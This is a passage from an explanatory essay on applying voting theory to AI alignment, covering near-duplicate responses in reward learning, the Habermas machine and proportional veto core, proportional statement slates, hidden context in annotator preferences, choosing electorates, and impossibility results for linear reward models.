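However, the weights don't make A win in the example with 60 and 40 voters. If A has half the weight and B and B′ a quarter each, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.575, because B still gets credit for beating B′ unanimously. The theorem behind the repair excludes this case by assuming that people value nearby responses almost equally and therefore choose between them almost at random. Under that assumption, adding a response close enough to an old one changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount, a guarantee that standard reward learning doesn't offer. In the example, A wins if fewer than 90 per cent of voters prefer B to its copy, B′. But the assumption fails if people reliably notice that one version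 is slightly better, because nearly all of them then vote for it.

Procaccia and colleagues tried the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-copies of descriptions. The rewards from the weighted version barely changed. The researchers say that they built this case to expose the problem, and that how often near-copies cause trouble in practice is an open question.

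The repair also depends on how trainers measure similarity. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose the embedding, the distance and the boundaries of the space. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" could be close together in an embedding, though people value them very differently. A bizarre response with no neighbours gets a large weight, so beating it counts heavily. The method approximates an election in which every point in the space is a candidate, including points that don't correspond to anything a person would write.

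### The Habermas machine and the insult

The Habermas machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024, is perhaps the best-known system for voting on generated text. It helps a group find a statement of its members' common ground. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine's two rounds of voting. Members first write down their opinions, and a language model drafts 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the 16, and a voting rule picks the winner. The machine repeats this until it has four winners, so the predicted rankings eliminate 60 of the 64 drafts before anyone votes. The members then rank the remaining four, and the same rule picks the final statement.

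Tessler's team tested the machine in a citizens' assembly and found that members' views moved towards a common position. On average, minority opinions had some influence on the winning text. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) add in *Generative Social Choice* that participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

The machine uses the Schulze rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and is independent of clones. Tessler's team chose it for its independence of clones, which seems ideal for a model that repeats itself. Chooi and colleagues describe a case where this property does harm. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slim majority prefers the insult. Because the rule is independent of clones, it treats the 99 as one, and the insult wins.

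Nobody would call that common ground. The number of copies is useful here because it marks the insult as a fringe statement. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang also co-wrote this work, although their earlier paper treats the number of copies as a nuisance. The two positions are compatible. A rule should ignore the proportions in a pool if they are an accident of sampling. But if people have deliberately accepted a distribution as a fair starting point, a rule can use it to decide how much influence each group deserves.

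### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues build such a rule from the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of voters a right to block statements, in proportion to the group's size. Let D be the generator distribution, n the number of voters and ε a small tolerance. A coalition T blocks statement a if there is a set S of statements such that every member of T prefers everything in S to a, and

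D(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

The ε-proportional veto core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

With ε at zero, a coalition of 30 per cent of voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives and these make up more than 70 per cent of the model's output. In the insult example, neutral statements make up 99 per cent of the output, so any group of more than 1 per cent of voters can block the insult if its members all prefer the neutral statements. The majority can't block the neutral statements, because it prefers only the insult to them, and the insult makes up 1 per cent of the output.

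The protection disappears if the model generates a different mix of statements. Suppose it writes 99 insults and one neutral statement. Blocking the insults would take more than 99 per cent of the voters, so the minority could not do it, while the slim majority could easily block the neutral statement.

A core is useful only if it isn't empty. Chooi and colleagues prove that the statements in the ε-core always make up at least a share ε of the model's output. In the proof, the n voters take turns removing the statements they like least among those that remain, each up to a share (1 − ε)/n of the output. A share ε is left at the end.

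Now suppose a coalition T could block a surviving statement a with a set S. Because a was never struck out, members of T struck out only statements they liked no better than a, so they struck out nothing in S. Together they struck out a share of |T|(1 − ε)/n, which is at least |T|/n − ε. But by the definition of blocking, the share outside S is less than |T|/n − ε. They would have run out of other statements and had to strike out a, which contradicts its survival, so no coalition can block a surviving statement.

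The tolerance ε is necessary when there are infinitely many statements. For example, a model might write statement 1 half the time, statement 2 a quarter of the time, and so on. If every voter prefers higher-numbered statements, then for any statement, they all prefer the next one, so the core is empty when ε is zero.

### How many questions does it take?

Voters cannot strike out a share of all possible texts, so Chooi and colleagues assume that an algorithm can learn about the statements and the voters only through two kinds of query. A generative query returns one random statement from the model. In a discriminative query, a voter picks either the worst statement in a set or the better of two.

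Their algorithm draws a batch of statements, picks a voter at random, deletes that voter's least favourite and repeats with another random voter until one statement is left. With high probability, that statement is in the ε-core. Up to logarithmic factors, the required batch size grows as 1/ε², but it doesn't depend on the number of voters or on the distribution. For each sampled statement outside the core, the proof only has to show that the samples represent one blocking coalition and its preferred set accurately enough, so it doesn't have to check every possible coalition.

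No algorithm can do fundamentally better. Suppose voters are split evenly between two statements, and the model writes one of them slightly more than half the time. If the imbalance is larger than ε, only the more common statement is in the core, and identifying it takes on the order of 1/ε² draws. A batch of order 1/ε will probably contain a good statement, so drawing one is easier than recognizing it. Because the voters are exactly tied, the rule's choice in this example depends on which statement the model writes more often.

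If ε and the chance of failure are both 0.05, the formula requires about 48,000 statements for the guarantee to hold, and the first voter would have to find the worst of them. With pairwise questions, the whole procedure would take more than a billion comparisons. The Habermas machine generates 16 drafts at a time. That many drafts are guaranteed to include a member of the ε-core with 95 per cent probability only if ε is about 0.17 or more.

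Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. For each of six political topics, GPT-5 mini wrote 100 statements from the viewpoints of 100 invented people, then ranked all the statements for each person. The researchers applied several voting rules to random samples of 20 voters and 20 statements. They measured each winner by its critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which no coalition among all 100 voters could block it. On abortion, a veto rule averaged 0.0008, Borda count 0.0075, Schulze 0.0108, instant runoff 0.0203 and plurality 0.0865. Plurality did worse than a random statement, which averaged 0.0609. The rules ranked in the same order on the other five topics.

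The veto rule was expected to win, because critical ε measures what the rule is designed to achieve. Schulze's critical ε of 0.0108 is arguably more interesting. It means that no coalition could block the winner by more than about one percentage point, so the majoritarian rule rarely overrode minorities among these simulated voters. The main argument for the veto core is therefore its guarantee against rare disasters like the insult.

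### Several statements instead of one

Sometimes a group has no common ground worth stating, so Fish and colleagues look instead for a slate, a short list of statements that together represent everyone. They see two obstacles to ordinary voting on open-ended questions. Voters can't choose an option that isn't on the ballot, as when the Brexit referendum offered no compromise between staying in the European Union and leaving it. And even a process that can generate new options needs a way to predict how people would judge them. Fish and colleagues use a language model for both tasks. They first prove what a procedure guarantees if the model's answers are perfect, then test how close the model comes to that.

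The generative query here is far more demanding than a random draw. It takes a group of people and a number r, and must return the statement that makes the r-th most satisfied member as satisfied as possible. A discriminative query predicts how one person would rate one statement.

Suppose five statements must represent 100 people. The procedure finds the statement that maximizes the 20th-highest rating, assigns it to the 20 people who like it most, and repeats this with the other 80. The result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. Each statement represents an equal number of people, and there is no group of 20 or more who all rate their assigned statements below some level θ when another possible statement would get a rating of at least θ from every member.

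No such group can exist. If one did, the whole group would still have been waiting when its first member received a statement, so the query could have returned the statement the group wanted. All 20 recipients of the statement it did return, including that member, must therefore have rated it at least θ. The guarantee covers all possible statements, even ones that nobody has written.

To test the whole process, the researchers collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion and produced five statements. They then asked another 100 people to rate the statements, and matched each person to one of the five. Of these people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". Real people judged the text, so the trial is better evidence than most experiments in this field. It can't confirm the guarantee itself, because nobody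 can ask people about every possible statement.

GPT-4o predicted people's ratings well, with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and put 86.7 per cent of pairs with different ratings in the right order. It was poor at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers found the groups with a clustering algorithm and used the model only to write for them.

Prompt length is another constraint. With 100 people and five statements, no procedure can guarantee representation if each generative query covers only 16 people. For larger populations, even queries that cover an eighth of the people require exponentially many attempts in the worst case. The proofs rely on unusual populations, in which every small group has a statement that it alone likes. If opinions have more structure, random samples are enough, and the sample size needed depends on the length of the slate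 and the complexity of opinion but not on the size of the population.

A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), shows how errors weaken the guarantee. If predicted ratings can be wrong by β levels and the model's statements can fall short by δ levels, a group may have a complaint worth up to 2β + δ levels, and no algorithm can guarantee a lower limit. When both errors are one level, the limit is three levels, which is a lot on a six- or seven-level scale.

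The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word budget. If 90% of people hold one opinion and 10% hold the opposite, those opinions get 90% and 10% of the words. The researchers tested this on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' proposals for Bowling Green, Kentucky. Their system had the highest average rating on all four datasets, although GPT-4o supplied the ratings. For Bowling Green it scored 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, against 3.06 for giving GPT-4o all the comments and asking for a proportional summary.

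A chatbot could answer a contested question in the same way, by giving each view space in proportion to its support. This would suit a question about city planning, but on a factual question it would give a tenth of the answer to a false belief held by a tenth of the public.

### Choosing the text word by word

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) object that both the Habermas machine and generative social choice let the language model control the agenda. Each system asks the model for complete statements, and nobody can see which compromises it made while writing them. Blair and Larson instead apply social choice to every token, the word or piece of a word that a model adds at each step.

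One approach represents each participant by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The probability that the model gives to a continuation stands for how much the participant likes it. In one example, one person favours solar power and another favours nuclear. After "We should", both models give "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. They then give "with a diverse portfolio" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities of the two phrases gives the complete statement a value of 0.56 for the first person and 0.63 for the second. "Go nuclear" has values of 0.2 and 0.6. A rule that compares statements by their lower value chooses the diverse portfolio, because 0.56 is higher than 0.2.

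For random outputs, they choose the lottery over complete statements that maximizes the product of everyone's expected values. No coalition would gain by reassigning its proportional share of the probability to other statements. Finding this lottery requires the whole tree of possible texts, which grows exponentially with text length. To choose a single statement, they therefore search only part of the tree, with no guarantee for the result.

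On three topics from the Habermas machine's data, Blair and Larson measured how improbable each finished statement was under the participant model that gave it the lowest probability, so lower scores are better. Their best search method averaged 2.87, picking the best of four ordinary drafts averaged 6.35, and the original Habermas machine averaged 15.69. The comparison favors the search method, because the search optimizes the same kind of score and the Habermas machine's text came from a different language model. The link to real preferences is also weak. When Blair and Larson compared such probabilities with people's ratings of statements about abortion, they found a correlation that they call somewhat low. The method also favors short statements, because it multiplies probabilities and almost every extra word worsens the score.

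The language model still controls the agenda because, in practice, a base model proposes the few tokens that the search considers at each step. A phrase can't win if its tokens are never proposed, however much the participants would have liked it.

### Who chooses the generator?

In all these systems, whoever picks the generator decides which options voters can choose and, under some rules, how much each group's objections count. Chooi and colleagues tested what happens when the generator doesn't suit the voters. They asked GPT models to write a common-ground statement on abortion, first for the mixed population of invented people and then for a population of conservatives only. The table gives the average critical ε (lower is better).

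| How the statement was chosen | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule on 20 statements | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model knew only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model saw 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model saw 20 statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model saw descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement from the pool | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

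With mixed voters, the common ground the model predicted was close to the voters' own. With conservative voters, a model that knew only the topic did worse than a random statement from the pool, and even giving it the voters' rankings didn't bring its score below 0.19. Abortion was the extreme case, and on four of the other five topics this model did better than a random statement when it knew only the topic. These voters were simulated too, but a designer who tested only on a mixed population could easily miss this failure.

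Treating all possible texts equally doesn't solve the problem. Chooi and colleagues imagine statements as points from 0 to 1, with 99 voters who like only 0 and one who likes only 1. A uniform distribution gives both points probability zero, so a rule that uses it may ignore the only two statements anyone wants.

One alternative they discuss is a base model, which has had no training on human feedback and seems more politically moderate than the models companies release. The agenda would then depend on what the base model learned from its training text. Another is to make each statement common in proportion to its total value to the voters. This would make well-liked statements harder to block, but it requires knowing those values in advance, which would leave little need for a vote.

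In their own experiments, they pick a voter at random and have the model write a statement from that person's point of view. This method is easier to defend, because a view held by 5 per cent of the voters makes up about 5 per cent of the statements, however often the model would have written it unprompted. It still relies on the model to write what those people would have written, and it needs an agreed list of voters to draw from.

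## Which votes belong to the same election?

Even with a fair pool of responses, someone has to decide which votes to count together. In a town election, all the residents choose between the same candidates for the same job. Chatbot users type millions of different prompts, and two people who type the same words may need different answers. Holding a separate vote in each context therefore requires a rule for when two contexts count as the same.

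### Too few ballots or the wrong ones

One option is to hold a separate election for each context that differs in a way that could matter, but the number of elections can quickly become unmanageable. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) took 1,881 queries from chatbot benchmarks and had language models write follow-up questions whose answers would help in responding. For example, if someone asks whether coffee is healthy, it helps to know whether they have high blood pressure. The average query had about nine follow-up questions, and people who checked a sample considered roughly three quarters of them important. Seven questions with three possible answers each make 2,187 contexts for one query. If opinion in a context divides 60 to 40, it takes about 370 ballots to measure the split to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Measuring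 opinion on a single pair of responses this precisely in every context would take about 800,000 ballots.

Real datasets have far fewer ballots than this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, which has four annotators for each pair of responses, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. A majority of three people chosen at random from a population split 60 to 40 will side with the minority 35 per cent of the time. If the organizers also separated contexts by user and conversation history, almost no context would have more than one ballot.

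The other option is to draw contexts coarsely and pool the ballots. Suppose people ask a chatbot about the maximum dose of a drug, and it can give the full dosing table, a hedged summary or a referral to a pharmacist. Half of those who ask are clinicians, who all rank the table first, the summary second and the referral last. Of the lay users, 80 per cent rank the referral first, then the summary, then the table. The other 20 per cent rank the summary first, then the referral, then the table. The average Borda points are:

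| Voters | Table | Summary | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Lay users | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Everyone | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The summary wins the pooled vote, but clinicians voting separately would elect the table, and lay users would elect the referral. Separate elections would give 90 per cent of people their first choice, compared with 10 per cent in the pooled election.

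Changing the voting rule doesn't help much. In head-to-head votes, the table ties with both other responses, and the summary beats the referral by 60 to 40. The Copeland rule therefore also picks the summary. A maximal lottery can be any mixture of the table and the summary, but it never includes the referral, which most lay users want.

The pooled result also depends on recruitment. The summary wins only if clinicians make up between 37.5 and 54.5 per cent of the voters. The referral wins below that range, and the table wins above it. A company that hires more clinicians as annotators could therefore change what lay users read, even if nobody's opinion changed.

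The summary is a mistake only if the chatbot can tell clinicians from lay users. If it can't, it has to treat them alike, and the summary is a reasonable compromise because it is nobody's last choice. So there is no point in holding separate elections for contexts that the chatbot can't distinguish. In practice, it often has only the user's word to go on. The context is then "someone who claims to be a nurse", which includes some people who aren't nurses, and voters might want a more cautious answer for that group than for real nurses.

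Pooling the votes of two groups is sometimes harmless. A pooled Borda score is a weighted average of the scores in each group, so a response that wins in both groups also wins when the organizers combine the votes. But they can't know that the winners match unless they hold separate elections first. They have to guess which differences matter, and their guess can change the winner even if the ballots stay the same, just as moving electoral district boundaries can.

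### Hidden context

What a pooled vote leaves out is usually called hidden context. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines it as any information that affects people's comparisons but that the reward model doesn't receive. A response *a* has utility *u*(*a*, *z*), where *z* is the hidden context. The data show only how often people choose *a* over *b*, which is the share of cases where *u*(*a*, *z*) is greater than *u*(*b*, *z*), with ties counting as half.

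Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users are in this group and each lose one unit of utility if the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20 per cent each gain ten. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80 per cent of the comparisons go against it. The usual training method, which pools hidden contexts by Borda count, would therefore train the chatbot to leave the grant out.

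The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the scores for response a follow a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a), and

Pr(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training fits both to the recorded choices. The share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the means, r², then measures how much the responses themselves explain. A low r² suggests that something important is missing.

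They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. When they trained on each half separately, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When they trained on both halves together without indicating which criterion each comparison used, r² fell to 0.53.

The missing label mattered on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. A second version of the new method did so 32 per cent of the time when it judged responses by their average scores, but 13 per cent when it used the very bottom of each response's predicted range.

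These figures are for small reward models from 2023 and are now out of date. The test conditions were also favourable, since the researchers had hidden the context themselves and knew what to look for. The concept has lasted, however, and the dosing example shows the method's limits. The table and the referral would get wide ranges of scores, because each suits one group and fails the other, while the summary would get a narrow range. Judging responses by the bottom of their range would therefore favour the summary, which wins in neither context. A wide range is a sign that something is missing, but it doesn't show what is missing.

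The variable z also covers too much. It can stand for a user's profession, an annotator's moral views or a moment of carelessness. The organizers can ask about a profession, but they have to weigh moral views against each other, and the best remedy for carelessness is to ask again.

### Missing context or different values?

The ballots about drug doses have two possible explanations. Everyone may agree that clinicians should get the table and lay users the referral, with each voter having answered for people like themselves. Or the clinicians may think everybody has a right to the table, while the lay users think a chatbot should never provide it. To find out, the organizers could state who is asking and have both groups vote again. The disagreement would disappear under the first explanation and remain under the second.

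Malaviya and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this kind. Three people compared each pair of responses, either with no information about the user or with invented answers to the follow-up questions. Agreement was measured as the average share of judges who gave the most common verdict. Without context, it was between 66 and 71 per cent. When the judges saw the context but the responses stayed the same, it rose by 2.7 to 5.3 points, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. When the models also wrote their responses for that context, agreement rose significantly for one pair of models, by 8.7 points.

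Even the higher figures represent little agreement. Three people who chose between two responses by tossing coins would average 75 per cent on this measure, or somewhat less if they could also declare a tie. So context seems to remove only a modest part of the disagreement. With 100 queries per pair of models, though, the samples could have been too small to detect a real effect. Language-model judges gained more from the same information, 8 to 11 points, perhaps because they check stated requirements more mechanically.

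Zhang and colleagues instead read examples of disagreement and classified the causes. One disagreement could have several causes. They counted an unclear task as a cause in 20 per cent of disagreements in MultiPref and 22 per cent in HelpSteer2, length in 38 and 44 per cent, and errors in the responses in 14 and 24 per cent. These categories don't separate context from values very well. An annotator who prefers the shorter answer may like brevity, or may be picturing a reader in a hurry.

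Experts disagree too. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental-health prompts. They used the same detailed scales, after practising them together in a 90-minute session. Depending on the scale, only 9 to 30 per cent of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. In interviews, one psychiatrist cared most about avoiding direct harm, another about whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third about cultural background.

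Part of this gap is a difference in strictness, which matters less in a vote because two psychiatrists can rank the responses in the same order even if one scores everything two points lower. But the interviews also suggest a real conflict of values that missing context makes worse. The strictest psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, because nobody knew how isolated a user was or whom they could consult. Given those facts, this psychiatrist might have been more lenient, but how careful to be without them is also a question of values.

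Some disagreement has neither of these causes. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had judged nearly the same thing more than once. One annotator had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When people rated the harmfulness of prompts that differed only in wording, 29 per cent of their paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. Dividing voters into finer groups can't resolve one person's inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that annotators may read "helpful" as informative, supportive or practical. Annotators who read the word differently are answering different questions, and clearer instructions would help more than a better voting rule.

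Sometimes one response can serve several contexts. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. An answer that explains both dates removes the need for two elections. A dosing table for clinicians is harder to combine with a referral for lay users, because lay users can read the table too.

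Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge which of three responses to each of 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two responses had majority support. The researchers see this as evidence that choosing one winner discards valid points of view. However, the participants accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, at least two responses would have had majority support on about 80 per cent of the prompts. The result therefore shows only that people often find more than one answer acceptable. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they saw the questions differently.

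All these studies start from disagreement, but missing context can also do harm when everyone agrees. If ten annotators all imagine that a healthy adult asked the question, they may unanimously approve advice that is dangerous for the person who actually asked it.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice, first without a description of the user and then with one. For the most vulnerable users, the description lowered the average rating of the same advice from 5 out of 7 to 3. Because one judge gave both ratings by the same criteria, a conflict of values between voters can't explain the drop. Adding up to five facts about the user to the prompt itself didn't close the gap, so even a fairly informative prompt can leave out what matters.

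In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied a similar method to 15,555 real health conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For each conversation, they built a profile from what the user had revealed in earlier ones. About a quarter of the conversations that a language-model judge had rated safe without the profile were rated unsafe with it. Fitness advice changed most, going from one of the safest topics to one of the riskiest. The exact share is uncertain because no doctor checked the ratings, and a list of someone's illnesses gives the judge more grounds for rating advice unsafe. But the facts that changed the ratings came from the users, often long before the question they affected.

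None of this research reliably measures how much disagreement comes from context and how much from values, but it does suggest when to count votes from different contexts separately. It makes more sense to separate them when a known fact about the user would make a popular answer harmful, even if the annotators currently agree. Disagreement is a poor guide because much of it remains when people know the context.

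### Who gets to vote?

In the dosing example, clinicians and lay users each voted on the outputs their own group reads. Other electorates are possible, though this one seems natural. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write an eviction letter. The landlord wants the most effective letter, the tenant might prefer that the chatbot refuse, and the public might accept a letter that stays within the law and explains the tenant's rights.

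If only the user votes, there is nothing to aggregate and the vote becomes personalization. This suits a question about what to cook. It works less well when users ask because they can't judge the answer, or when the answer affects somebody else, as when a mother asks about her child's medicine. Of the health conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, only 46 to 64 per cent, depending on the country, were about the user's own health. In Nigeria, 11 per cent of women's health conversations concerned a dependent.

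Conitzer and colleagues argue that ideally everyone an AI system affects should count, with representatives for those who can't easily express a preference, such as small children. On this view, the electorate for a single response depends on the context.

*Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives* (Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo, 2023) describes a small system that works this way. In a simulated crossing of two one-way roads, a traffic light polls the drivers on the incoming lanes every five seconds. Each driver always wants traffic as a whole to have either fewer stops or shorter waits. Drivers overall are split evenly between the two, but the split among those at the crossing keeps changing.

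Two controllers, one trained for each aim, score the two possible settings of the light. Under majority voting, the light follows the controller with more votes. Proportional voting adds the two controllers' scores, weighted by their share of the votes, so if seven out of ten drivers want fewer stops, the scores from the controller trained for that aim get a weight of 0.7. A controller trained only to reduce stops never changed the light, so drivers on one road waited forever. Both voting methods avoided this, and proportional voting usually did better than majority voting. In light traffic, though, a fixed formula that combined the two aims without using votes did better than proportional voting.

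The simulation is simple, but it shows how past decisions can change an electorate. Drivers stuck at a red light stay at the crossing and keep voting, while those who get through lose their vote until they return. If only a chatbot's current users could vote, the opposite problem would arise, because people it serves badly may stop using it and lose their vote. The crossing's list of voters is unusually clear, but it still leaves out pedestrians and people who live nearby.

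A vote of the general public avoids these problems and provides far more possible voters, but most of them will know little about the situation and have nothing at stake. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a jury, instead of a single evaluator, rank each set of responses, then combining the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training. They also ask whether experienced evaluators should have more votes, which would break the democratic norm that all ballots count equally. The case for giving clinicians more weight on drug doses is strong, because they know what an overdose does. The case for giving lawyers more weight on the eviction letter is much weaker, because a lawyer may know more than the tenant but has less to lose.

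They also suggest giving different groups different AI systems. The groups could be fixed beforehand, such as countries, or formed afterwards from people who gave similar feedback. In the dosing example, grouping people by their feedback would produce three groups, and each could have its first choice. But the chatbot would still have to work out which group a new user belongs to, and it couldn't tell a lay user who prefers the summary from one who prefers the referral.

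Nobody can poll the tenant while the landlord waits for the AI's reply, and in most contexts annotators have to vote in place of the people affected. Their votes mean little unless they know whether to vote for what the tenant would want or for what they themselves consider fair.

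## Can votes already cast settle prompts that nobody has voted on?

Annotators have seen almost none of the prompts a chatbot answers, so trainers have to infer the right response to a new prompt from votes on other prompts. They can pool all the votes into a single reward model and use it to score the new responses. Or they can model each voter separately, predict how each would vote on the new prompt, and count the predicted votes.

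### One set of weights for everyone

The Borda proof assumes that a reward model can give each response any score, regardless of the scores it gives others. Old votes would not help such a model score responses to a new prompt. Real reward models use one set of parameters to score all responses, which lets them score responses that nobody has judged but also breaks some of the voting rule's guarantees.

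In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. As in Dai and Fleisig's model, each voter has their own weights for a response's features and ranks responses by the weighted sum. The reward must also be a weighted sum, ⟨θ, x⟩, where x is the list of a response's features and θ is one list of weights for everyone. A voting rule takes the voters' rankings and returns θ. In practice, the features might come from a language model with its final layer removed, and trainers would then fit only θ.

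Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training can then reverse a unanimous preference. Their proof doesn't fix all the numbers, but it is easy to fill them in for a version with four responses that Hollender and Kraiczy describe. Suppose two voters give the two features weights of 1 and 4, and a third voter gives them −1 and 0. All three compare every pair of responses:

| Response | Features | Value to voters 1 and 2 | Value to voter 3 | Fitted score |
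|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.86 |
| B | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.54 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (−0.02, 0.01) | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.004 |

The weights that fit these votes best are about 0.32 and 0.22. Every voter prefers D to C, but the model scores D lower. Linear weights could have ranked the two correctly, since the first two voters' own weights do. Those weights give the order A, B, D, C, and a majority agrees with that order on every pair. The trained model therefore violates both unanimity and the requirement to return the majority's ranking whenever some weights can produce it.

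This happens because the voters split two to one on each of the other five pairs. With large weights, the model would predict lopsided votes on those pairs, so minimizing the loss keeps the weights moderate. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a budget. C and D have nearly the same features, so with moderate weights the model predicts an almost even split between them, whichever one it ranks higher. Ranking D above C would hardly improve the fit on that pair and would worsen it on the others.

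The gap of 0.004 is small, but the error can be much larger on new prompts. Suppose a new prompt has two responses whose features differ by (−2, 1), the same direction as the difference between D and C but a hundred times as large. Any voter who ranks by a weighted sum of features and prefers D to C must also prefer the first new response, so the votes already cast settle the new case unanimously. But the model scores the first response 0.41 lower than the second and predicts that only 40 per cent of people will choose it.

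More votes wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that every voter ranks every response. Most other loss functions wouldn't help either, because the theorem covers nearly all the ones trainers would consider using. It applies to any loss that can fall below its value for a tie and is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing as the model's error grows.

### What a repair costs

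One possible fix is to train the reward model on majority labels, which makes it a version of the Copeland rule. Ge and colleagues show that in the linear setting this restores majority consistency but not unanimity. No rule based only on the winner of each head-to-head vote can guarantee unanimity in that setting.

The reason is that a linear score can't rank a compromise first. Suppose there are three features, and each of three voters cares mainly about a different one. Three specialist responses each score 1 on a different feature and 0 on the rest. Three more responses each score −1 on a different feature and 0 on the rest, and every voter ranks these at the bottom. A compromise response scores ¼ on all three features. Each voter ranks their favourite specialist first and the compromise second, so the compromise beats every specialist by two votes to one and is the Condorcet winner.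 But its reward is at most three quarters of the largest weight (ignoring signs), and one of the other responses has a reward equal to that weight, so the compromise never comes first, whatever the weights are.

The impossibility proof uses a larger case of this kind, with five voters and four features. The rule has to rank some response above the compromise. Whichever response that is, all five voters prefer the compromise to it in some set of ballots with exactly the same majority results. A rule that uses only majority results gives the same ranking for all of these sets of ballots.

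Ge and colleagues find a rule that satisfies both conditions, called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It allows only rankings that some weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. First place goes to the response with the most head-to-head wins among those that can come first in such a ranking. The rule fills each later place the same way. A computer can do this efficiently by solving a series of small linear programs.

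However, the rule does not satisfy separability, the property that if two groups of voters each produce the same ranking, they also produce it when combined. The linear version of the Kemeny rule, which picks the possible ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with voters, satisfies separability and majority consistency but not unanimity. With thousands of annotators, one careless click is enough to break unanimity, so a guarantee that covers only unanimous preferences will rarely apply.

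The leximax rule ranks a fixed list of responses, and many different weights usually produce the same ranking of that list. But those weights can give different ranks to a response that isn't on the list, which is a further problem for new prompts.

### Bigger models and better data

Real reward models are not linear, so Hollender and Kraiczy also consider richer reward functions while keeping the voters linear. They prove that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or, given suitable limits on the parameters, a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. In both cases, three voters and two features are enough for unanimity to fail.

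These proofs start with a fixed model size and then construct a set of responses on which a model of that size fails. For a polynomial of degree k, the set has k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The results show that no fixed size works for every dataset, but a large model may still work on a particular one. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that transformers, the networks behind language models, have the same weakness. Neither paper measures how often it matters in practice.

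Their positive result comes from changing the data instead of the model. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters have different directions, linear training respects unanimity. This guarantee covers every possible pair of responses, including pairs that nobody has compared, so it is the most relevant one for new prompts.

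With such even data, each voter's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that voter's weights. Suppose there is a direction that every voter prefers and θ doesn't. Hollender and Kraiczy show that θ can then be turned, without changing its length, to reduce its angle to every voter's weights. This lowers every voter's loss, so the original θ can't have minimized the loss.

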